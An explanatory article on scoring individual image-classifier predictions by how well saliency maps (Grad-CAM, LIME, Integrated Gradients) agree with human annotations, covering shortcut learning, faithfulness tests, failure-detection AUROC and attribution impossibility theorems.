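# Judging single neural network predictions by how well saliency maps agree with human annotations

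## What it means to score one prediction against human judgement

An image classifier, now usually a neural network, takes a picture and returns a label. A saliency map for one such label gives every pixel a number for how much it mattered to the result. To judge whether a network reached its label sensibly, people often compare the map with the part of the picture that a person has marked as relevant. An agreement score is a single number for how closely the two match. The same comparison works on text, with words in place of pixels.

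Such scores are of interest largely because a network can give the correct label for the wrong reason. MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* gives the example of a network that might correctly label a skin lesion as cancerous because of an unrelated blip in the clinical photograph. Counting right and wrong labels would not reveal this problem.

### One picture and the evidence about it

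*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph that a network wrongly labelled "arctic fox" because of the snow. The network had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Four pieces of information bear on this decision.

The prediction is the label the network chose, "arctic fox". ImageNet records a correct label for every photograph, and this prediction was wrong because it did not match that label. The network computes a raw number for each category, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of the predicted category is the usual measure of the network's confidence. The saliency map came from LIME, a method that blanks out patches of the picture many times and uses the changes in the output to work out which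 patches mattered. Boggust and colleagues kept the five patches that counted most in favour of the predicted label, which in this case were on the snow. The reference region was a box that a person had drawn around the object in the picture. The patches overlapped little with the box, so the agreement score was low.

A network's confidence is an imperfect check on a single prediction, because the network can be confident when it is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. When it misread real digits, the average was still 86%. Users get no warning of such errors from the output.

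Many medical classifiers make yes-or-no decisions instead of choosing one label from a list. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, studied networks that check a chest X-ray for a dozen findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding is one decision. The network flags the finding when its score passes a threshold, and the score's distance from the threshold serves as the confidence. The network can err by flagging a finding that is absent (a false positive) or by failing to flag one that is present (a missed finding).

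A radiologist can outline a real collapsed lung even when the network misses it, so a false negative can still be compared with a human annotation. A false positive has a saliency map but no collapsed lung for a radiologist to outline, so there is no annotated region to compare the map with. Chapagai and colleagues compared their maps with the outline of the whole chest, which is available for almost any chest X-ray.

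### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the label in the data but is not a sound reason for it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons, always placing the stars at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with this arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. They also cite cases from practice, including a classifier that recognised cows on grassland but failed on cows elsewhere. Another classifier detected pneumonia on X-rays partly by identifying the hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token in the image, and combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

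A classifier can reach right answers through a shortcut. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes one trained on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to label an animal a wolf if the picture had snow, or a light background at the bottom. On ten test photographs, it misclassified the one husky on snow and the one wolf without snow, and got the other eight right. All ten decisions were badly grounded, but a list of its errors would include only two of them.

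A network can also use evidence outside the object without taking a shortcut. In another photograph from Boggust and colleagues, a network correctly recognised an electric locomotive, and the surrounding tracks mattered to the result. Locomotives run on tracks, so a person might well use them too. Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule a classifier ought to follow is "in the eye of the beholder". An annotator who draws a box around the locomotive and leaves out the tracks has already decided, perhaps without meaning to, that the network should not rely on them.

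### Faithfulness and plausibility

We have so far treated the snow as the reason for "arctic fox" because the saliency map marked it, but that inference holds only if the map is correct about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the system's actual reasons, so an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

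An agreement score is closer to a measure of plausibility, because it compares the map with what a person marked. Suppose the network relied on the snow but the person marked the animal. A faithful map would mark the snow and score low, while a map that marked the animal would score high and mislead anyone who trusted it. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human answers to test faithfulness, because they bring in expectations about what the model *should* do.

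Other tests include erasing the parts of the input that the map marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes, but each test rests on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that applies several of these tests, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem because the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

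### Measuring whether a score picks out errors

Before anyone uses a score as a warning, they need to know how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) allows any score intended to be high for correct predictions and low for failures. A system would then hold back every prediction that scores below some threshold. The score could be the softmax probability or, potentially, a measure of agreement between saliency maps and human annotations.

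A common yardstick is the AUROC for failure detection (the letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). In spite of the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one right prediction and one wrong prediction at random; the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score. Here is an invented example with five predictions:

| Prediction | Outcome | Agreement score | Confidence |
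|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| B | right | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | right | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| D | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| E | wrong | 0.20 | 0.85 |

Three right predictions and two wrong ones make six pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Each pair counts as one if the right prediction scores higher and as half if the two tie. On the agreement score, A and B each rank above both D and E, but C ranks below both, which gives four out of six, or 0.67. On confidence, the right prediction scores higher in every pair except B and E, which gives five out of six, or 0.83. A perfect score would reach 1, and an uninformative one 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong predictions tend to score higher than right ones.

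AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so confidence can be misleading and still be useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit-reading network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, yet its confidence reached an AUROC of 0.97 because its right answers generally had even higher probabilities. An AUROC above 0.5 also allows many exceptions, such as prediction C, which is right despite having the lowest agreement score in the table.

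Jaeger and colleagues distinguish this measure from the more familiar classification AUROC. For a pneumonia classifier, the classification AUROC is the chance that an X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher pneumonia score than one without. It describes how good the classifier is, but not whether anyone could tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

### Three questions for one score

Researchers have used agreement scores to judge whether the saliency method is good, whether the network made a particular decision for the right reason, and whether that decision is wrong. These questions came up at different times, and answering each one requires different assumptions.

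Researchers first compared saliency maps with human annotations to judge saliency methods rather than single predictions. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test called the pointing game. For each photograph of a crowded scene, each saliency method produced a map for a named object in it. The method scored a hit if the highest point of the map fell on the object. The object's name came from the true label, so a method could score a hit even if the classifier had got the photograph wrong. With one widely used network, the paper's own method averaged 85.1% hits on a standard set of test photographs, against 69.5% for always pointing at the centre of the picture. On a harder set, the figures were 53.8% and 27.7%.

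A miss in this game counts against the map, which makes sense if the network relies on the object. Zhang and colleagues show one case where it may not. Faucets often appear together with sinks, and in one photograph the map highlighted the faucet instead of the sink. They present this as a failure of the attention map, but if the network recognises sinks by their faucets, the map was accurate and the network had learned a shortcut.

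To assess whether a network made a decision for the right reason, one trusts the saliency map and judges the network, rather than the reverse. *Shared Interest*, a 2020 demonstration, took this approach with a general image classifier and a melanoma classifier, ranking individual images by how well the explanation matched the object's location. A workshop version of the same name followed in 2021, and Boggust and colleagues presented the full paper at a conference on human-computer interaction in 2022. They combined the scores with whether each prediction was correct to sort decisions into eight recurring patterns. Boggust cautioned in MIT News that the technique is only as good as the saliency methods it uses.

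A low score on one decision can come from the network, the saliency map, the reference region or the formula, and the score alone does not show which. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, point out that human judgement is subjective. A person can recognise a smile from the mouth, the cheeks or the eyes, so a network that uses the rest of the face scores lower against a reference region drawn around the mouth. The formula may also be at fault. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), which studies networks that estimate heart function from ultrasound, reports that an overlap measure can fail to distinguish a faithful explanation of an adequate network from the opposite case.

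Bang and colleagues also reviewed how people had used these scores up to 2024. They found that analysts had used them descriptively, on individual instances, to examine particular decisions or compare saliency methods, but not to compare models. They proposed averaging the scores over whole datasets.

Whether a prediction is correct is separate from whether the reasons for it were good. Boggust and colleagues show a truck clearing snow, which ImageNet labels "snowplow", that the network mislabelled "pickup" even though the saliency map closely matched the annotated box. The network labelled the locomotive on its tracks correctly, despite low agreement between the map and the annotation.

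A score could detect errors even if the saliency map is not faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random content words whenever the prediction is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The map has nothing to do with how the classifier works, but a reader who trusts predictions with sensible-looking maps will be better at telling right predictions from wrong ones with the map than without it.

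Real maps are not built this way, so only experiments can show whether agreement goes with correctness. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network, from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam, and compared the maps with the networks' own confidence. They note that earlier studies had mostly tested whether a map looks right, whereas a hospital needs a sign that a particular prediction is probably wrong before anyone knows the correct answer. An agreement score is hard to use for this because it requires a human annotation, and a radiologist who has already outlined the disease on an X-ray has little use for a warning that the network missed it.

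## How a saliency map is made for one prediction, and when it misreports the model

The saliency map used for an agreement score is computed separately, after the network has been trained, and different methods can highlight different parts of the same image for the same prediction. Four methods appear throughout this literature: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME.

### Four ways to make a map

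The plain-gradient method, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, takes a trained network, a picture and a category. For every pixel, it computes the gradient of the category's score, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Pixels with large gradients appear bright on the map. The map has one value per pixel and tends to be noisy, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

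A gradient measures only how a small change in the input affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show how this can mislead in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their example is a network with one input, whose output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map based on the gradient gives the input no credit, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

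Their own method, Integrated Gradients, also needs a baseline: an input that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. It moves in small steps from the baseline to the picture, computes the gradient at each step and averages the results. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the distance that the pixel has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the picture, x′ the baseline, F the network's output, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the values for all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The values also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black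 baseline, a black pixel stays the same along the path, so it receives zero however much the network relies on it.

Reasonable methods can also disagree when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole path. The Shapley approach, which the popular method SHAP draws on, gives each input half the credit. It switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages their contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". If a person had marked only the second input as relevant, the two maps would receive different agreement scores for the same output. Mathematicians have proved that Integrated Gradients is the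 only method with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof assumes a particular type of method and a particular path.

Grad-CAM works on a network's internal features instead of its pixels. A convolutional network passes the picture through many layers, each of which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, where the patterns can correspond to parts of objects and the grids still preserve their rough position. Let Aₖ(u,v) be the value of grid k at position (u,v), HW the number of positions (height times width), and y the category's raw score before softmax. Grad-CAM first gives each grid a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over the grid's positions:

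αₖ = (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u,v)

It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the category remains:

L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v))

The result is a coarse heat map, which software enlarges to the size of the image. In one of the chest X-ray networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained, the grid was 10 by 10 for a 320 by 320 pixel image, so each position covered a square 32 pixels wide. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the gradient amounts to assuming that a pattern matters equally wherever it occurs. When the evidence comes from a small lesion, averaging dilutes it into the background. The map also cannot show anything smaller than one grid position. A small reference region can therefore get a poor agreement score even if the network relied on exactly the right spot.

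LIME does not need access to the network's internals. It divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the network's probability for the chosen category on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the patches to these probabilities by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the network's probability for copy z, g(z) is the estimate from the weighted sum, and π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The saliency map shows the weight of each patch.

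Suppose a picture has only two patches, an animal and some snow. The network gives "arctic fox" a probability of 0.8 for the whole picture, 0.2 without the snow, 0.7 without the animal and 0.1 without either. Each of these probabilities equals 0.1, plus 0.6 if the snow is present and 0.1 if the animal is present, so LIME would give the snow six times the weight of the animal.

On text, LIME removes words instead of patches. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were from the atheism group.

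The initial division into patches limits what LIME can show. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of scanned documents, explains that this division sets the regions to which LIME assigns importance. If one patch contains both fur and snow, LIME cannot separate them. It also cannot explain a network that recognises old photographs by their sepia tone, an example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, because the tone is spread across the whole image.

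### Which category the map is for

Each of these methods draws a map for one category at a time. When the network misclassifies an input, an analyst can draw the map for the predicted category, the true category, or the difference between the two. This choice can completely change the agreement score.

Selvaraju and colleagues used a network that answers questions about photographs. They asked it for the colour of a fire hydrant that was red with a yellow cap. The Grad-CAM map for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap. Neither map was wrong, because each was made for a different answer.

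A saliency map for the true category can mark the right object even when the network has failed to recognise it. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals. This can happen because the map depends on the raw score of one category, while the probability depends on how that score compares with all the others. Selvaraju and colleagues present the result as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also shows that these maps can mislead anyone using them to score errors. The map for "boxer" would agree well with a box around the dog even though the network was almost certain that the picture showed an airliner.

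A map for the predicted category is closer to an explanation of the error. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for both the predicted and the correct category on photographs that a standard network had misclassified, and found that many seemingly unreasonable predictions had reasonable explanations. Some came from photographs for which more than one ImageNet label made sense. But the map for the predicted category can also mislead, because it includes evidence that favoured both labels equally. In the following invented example, a network labels a white dog in the snow "arctic fox":

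| Part of the picture | Points for "arctic fox" | Points for the correct label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Snow | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The maps for "arctic fox" and for the correct label are both strongest on the animal, so both would agree well with a box around it. But the animal slightly favoured the correct label, and the snow alone led the model to choose "arctic fox". Only a map of the difference between the two scores shows this. It is easy to compute with gradient methods, because the gradient of the difference is the difference between the two gradients.

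Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, call the ordinary question "Why husky?" pointwise and the question "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" contrastive. They argue that people often want an answer to the second question but get a map for the first. To test contrastive maps, they blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10% and tracked the gap between the two categories' probabilities. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, a common network, a contrastive version of Integrated Gradients scored 13.5, one of Grad-CAM scored 22.6, and the best method, which combines gradients from several layers, scored 25.1 (higher is better). They treated the network's top category as correct and compared it with the next most likely category of a similar kind, so the experiment does not show how well these maps explain actual errors.

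Some methods produce nearly the same map whichever label is being explained. *CASE* (2025) measured how much the most salient features overlap when the same method draws maps for different labels on the same picture. It tested five relatives of Grad-CAM on four network designs and two datasets. Most of the methods failed to distinguish between competing labels, even ones with very different meanings. For such a method, an agreement score gives little information about why the network preferred one label to another.

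Yes-or-no decisions, such as the X-ray findings, have no rival label to subtract. When a network misses a collapsed lung, a map for "collapsed lung" shows whatever evidence favoured the finding, which was evidently too little. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradients to mark regions that count against a category, which comes closer to explaining why the network did not flag the finding.

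### The map as a rearrangement of the score

For one common type of network, simple algebra gives the exact relation between the map and the score. These networks end in two steps. Average pooling replaces each feature grid with its average, and a linear layer multiplies the averages by learned weights wₖ, adds them up and adds a constant b, the bias. The score of a category is therefore

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u,v)

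The class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, applies the same weights at each position without averaging first:

M(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v)

Adding up the map over all positions gives Σₖ wₖ Σᵤᵥ Aₖ(u,v). According to the first formula, this is HW times the score without its bias. Hence

Σᵤᵥ M(u,v) = HW(z − b)

Grad-CAM produces the same map in these networks, except that it is scaled by a constant and its negative values are set to zero. The gradient of z with respect to any position of grid k is wₖ/HW, so Grad-CAM's weights are the network's weights divided by HW.

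A grid of two by two positions shows what follows from the identity. The second column of numbers below contains the same values as the first, but with the top left and the bottom right exchanged:

| Position | Original map | Rearranged map |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 6 | −1 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | −1 | 6 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 |
| z − b (sum divided by 4) | 2 | 2 |

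Suppose that a person has marked the top left as the relevant part. In the original map, the highest point lies in the reference region, along with 6 of the 9 units of positive evidence. In the rearranged map, the region contains no positive evidence at all. The score is the same in both cases. If the exchange happens in every feature grid at once, the scores of all other categories stay the same too, and so does the network's confidence. (The sum must include the negative value. After Grad-CAM has set it to zero, the total is 9, and the identity no longer holds.)

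Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map spatially rearranges evidence that the class score already summarises, rather than measuring the decision independently. An agreement score could still add something because, unlike the class score, it depends on where the evidence lies. Algebra cannot show whether this location helps to identify errors, so they tested it in their study of three hospital sites.

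The identity is exact only for the last layer. Each position in the final grid responds to a region of the picture much larger than the square it represents on the enlarged map, so when a square is bright, the decisive pixels may still lie outside it. The identity also does not apply to networks without the pooling step, such as the vision transformer in the same study, which divides a picture into patches.

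### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't compare a saliency map with a network's true reasons for a prediction, because nobody has a list of those reasons. Instead, they test for things that should happen if the map is faithful.

One early test of saliency maps replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. A map that describes what the network has learned should then change beyond recognition. A related test trains a network on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues introduced both tests in a 2018 paper, which Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) call a landmark in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. The 2018 paper found that some commonly used gradient-based methods failed. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues have since reported that methods which analyse the feature grids without using the category's gradient produce maps that barely change when the network's final layer is randomised.

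Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test in Chapagai and colleagues' study. After they randomised the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the vision transformer, where 1 would mean that the maps ranked all positions identically. Passing shows only that the map depends on the learned weights, and such a map could still mark the wrong places.

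Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of a photograph at a time, recorded how much the model's score changed, and compared the result with the saliency map. Over 2,510 photographs, the agreement was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for Guided Backpropagation, a refinement of plain gradients.

Deletion and insertion tests change pixels in the order the map ranks them. A deletion test removes pixels from most to least salient and tracks the probability of the category, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test starts from a blank or uninformative image and restores pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. The results of both tests depend on what replaces the missing pixels. The tests also produce images unlike any in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may drop for that reason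 alone.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues used these tests to check whether saliency maps that agree better with human annotations are also more faithful. They trained a network to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients, in which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They then trained a second version with the added objective that when an image is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should change in the same way. The training did not use the tumour outlines.

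| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest point of map inside tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of saliency inside tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of agreement improved clearly, but the three faithfulness tests gave mixed results. One improved, one got worse, and the third, which removes whole regions instead of single pixels, did not change overall but improved for some tumours and got worse for others. Akter and colleagues used a single random seed and one dataset, so the small differences may not mean much. Their main point depends only on the contrast between agreement and faithfulness, because someone who saw just the agreement scores would have concluded that the second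 network's explanations were better in general.

In the same experiment, both networks were right more than 94% of the time for pituitary tumours, yet the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. The maps may have been poor, or the networks may have used something other than the tumour, since earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour.

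### Planting the reason in advance

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by creating a shortcut themselves. Sun and colleagues trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added an artificial mark to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the training images that showed the condition, and to none of the others. The mark was a hospital tag in the corner, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanted strip that hid the lower part of the image. The more often the mark appeared in training, the better the networks did on test images with the same marks. At 100% they were almost perfect because they relied on the mark.

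Sun and colleagues tested the methods only on X-rays where adding the mark reversed the prediction, which shows that the network relied on the mark. They measured the share of marked pixels that fell in the saliency map's top 10%. SHAP did best among the methods that work on any network. It was very good at finding the tag but weak at finding the vertical lines, perhaps because it assigns importance to patches, and a patch can cover a small tag completely. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

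Earlier results were mixed. According to Sun and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues found in 2020 that many methods could reveal when a network relied on the background to tell birds from dogs, but in 2022 they tested gradient-based methods on X-rays of hands and knees and judged them ineffective at revealing shortcuts. The title of the 2022 paper refers to *unknown* spurious correlations. This matters because Sun and colleagues knew which pixels to check, while a radiologist looking at one map does not know whether there is a shortcut and may not notice a slightly brighter corner.

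The reverse approach is to find cases where the network demonstrably relied on the region that experts marked. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* for six models that take images and text and reply in words. They turned expert annotations from three X-ray collections into questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They kept a case only if the model answered correctly, changed its answer when an image-editing program removed the finding from the annotated box, and gave the same answer when the program altered the rest of the image instead. The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 1,880 cases that call for a direct answer and 2,060 that call for step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 3,940.

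Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus. MedFocus blacks out named parts of the anatomy and selects the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the answer. They turned each saliency map into boxes and measured the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared with the experts' boxes divided by the total area covered by both sets of boxes. The table gives the averages for direct answers, in percent.

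| Method | What it uses | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | internal attention weights | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Attention rollout | internal attention weights | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | relevance passed back through the layers | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | gradients and attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | gradients | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
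| Grad-CAM++ | gradients | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Prompting | the model's own answer | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Prompting with MedSAM | the model's answer, refined by a segmentation program | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Occlusion | covered patches | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| RISE | random masks | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| MedFocus | blacked-out anatomy | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

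No existing method did well on all three collections, and even the better scores overstate how well the methods work. Gradient-weighted attention scored highest of the 11 methods on ImaGenome, but its boxes covered nearly all of the annotated area in every collection, along with a large area outside it. On VinDr-CXR, only 8% of the area it marked was inside the experts' boxes. It scored well where those boxes were large.

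Converting the maps into boxes caused some of the poor results. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each method, the average IoU of Integrated Gradients doubled from 13.2 to 26.4, and occlusion rose from 20.4 to 25.8. MedFocus was still ahead at 37.9, but the benchmark somewhat favors it because both define importance by altering parts of the image.

The filters also do not guarantee that the whole box mattered. If a model used only the edge of an enlarged heart, removing the heart would change its answer, but a faithful map would highlight only the edge and overlap poorly with the box. Few cases passed the filters, too. One of the general-purpose models gave direct answers that were both correct and demonstrably based on the annotated region for only 2.3% of the questions.

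The first filter is the most important limitation for studying errors. Xiong and colleagues discarded every wrongly answered question because they could not reliably establish which region caused a wrong answer. The best-controlled test of saliency maps on X-rays therefore covers only correct decisions. The team did run MedFocus on the discarded questions, and its boxes generally overlapped less with the annotations there than in the final benchmark, but nobody had verified what the models relied on for those questions.

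### The impossibility theorems

The experiments don't show whether a better method could solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one popular family of methods, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot solve it, at least without further assumptions.

The theorems concern questions such as whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if one feature of this input changed a little. They apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when the network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same value as it would if its function were the whole network.

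There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the feature can vary continuously within a small range around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that range, as a black image usually does. Second, the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. For practical purposes, this holds for ordinary neural networks of reasonable size.

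Under these conditions, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, there is a network that has both. The example with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and three networks each output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Between those points, the first network's output rises to 1 by halfway and then stays flat, the second's rises steadily, and the third's rises to 2 by halfway and then falls to 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in all three cases, yet a slight increase in the input would leave the first output unchanged, raise the second and lower the third.

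The main theorem follows from this. Suppose that someone uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the network's local behaviour. Call the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis the specificity, and the chance of correctly accepting the second the sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable network. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, which exactly meets this limit, so no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss.

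Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the methods might work on trained networks, even if they fail on the least favourable ones. To test this, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME, to which the theorem does not apply, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. However, the image tests covered single pixels, while an agreement score concerns whole regions. A method that is useless for one pixel may still find a hospital tag, as SHAP did for Sun and colleagues.

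Another answer is that the theorem tests the methods for something they were not designed to do. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the network's output for a picture and its output for a baseline, and is not meant to predict the effect of changing a pixel slightly. In the three-network example, the value 1 correctly states how far the input raised the output from the baseline. This defence is sound, but it means a user cannot conclude that the label would change if a patch of snow that is bright on the map were a little darker in the picture, or that the network ignored a patch that is dark on the map.

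Saliency maps have also helped people find real faults in models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added pictures of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement confirmed the cause suggested by the maps. A single map without such a follow-up would have been much weaker evidence.

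*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a more recent theorem about features that carry overlapping information, as fur and snow do when arctic foxes always appear in winter. Under the theorem, no ranking of such features can be faithful to each network, stable across equally good networks, and complete, meaning it decides between every pair. If one network relies on fur and an equally accurate one relies on snow, a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about one of them. Stability is the easiest of the three to give up when judging a single decision, because the question is what that particular network did.

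Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question and answering it by testing the network directly. To find out whether a watermark affects a prediction, for example, one can repeatedly change the watermark's pixels and record the output. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a network whose output does not change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations would detect an effect of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. In the worst case, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

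## How agreement between a saliency map and a human annotation is measured

A saliency map's agreement score depends on the map itself, on which part of the input a person marked, and on the formula used to compare the map with the marked part.

### What people mark

The usual way to mark an object in a picture is to draw a box around it. An outline follows the object's edge, so it contains less background but takes longer to draw. An annotator in a hurry can click on one point, or a few. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation*, assembled eight collections of images whose reference regions came about in very different ways:

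| Task | Where the region came from |
|---|---|
| Man or woman in a photograph | annotators marked what they associated with the decision |
| Natural or urban scene | annotators marked what they associated with the decision |
| Glasses on a face | existing outlines of eyes and glasses |
| Prohibited items on security X-rays | boxes based on security inspectors' annotations |
| Lung nodules on CT scans | the area on which at least half of up to four radiologists agreed |
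| Pancreatic tumours on CT scans | a medical student's outline, corrected by a radiologist |
| Cats and dogs | the outline of the animal |
| Twenty kinds of everyday object | the outline of the object |

People marked their reasons only in the first two tasks. The regions in the other tasks show where the target is, and for the pets and everyday objects, the benchmark explicitly uses the outline as a substitute for a human explanation.

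Boggust and colleagues point out that the annotated region can differ greatly from the evidence a person needs. A person may need only the face to recognise a dog, but the region covers the whole animal. A hockey puck is just a round black object until one sees the player or the rink, which lie outside the region. A network that used exactly the same evidence as a person would get a lower agreement score in both cases. Some labels, such as a smile, also have several defensible regions.

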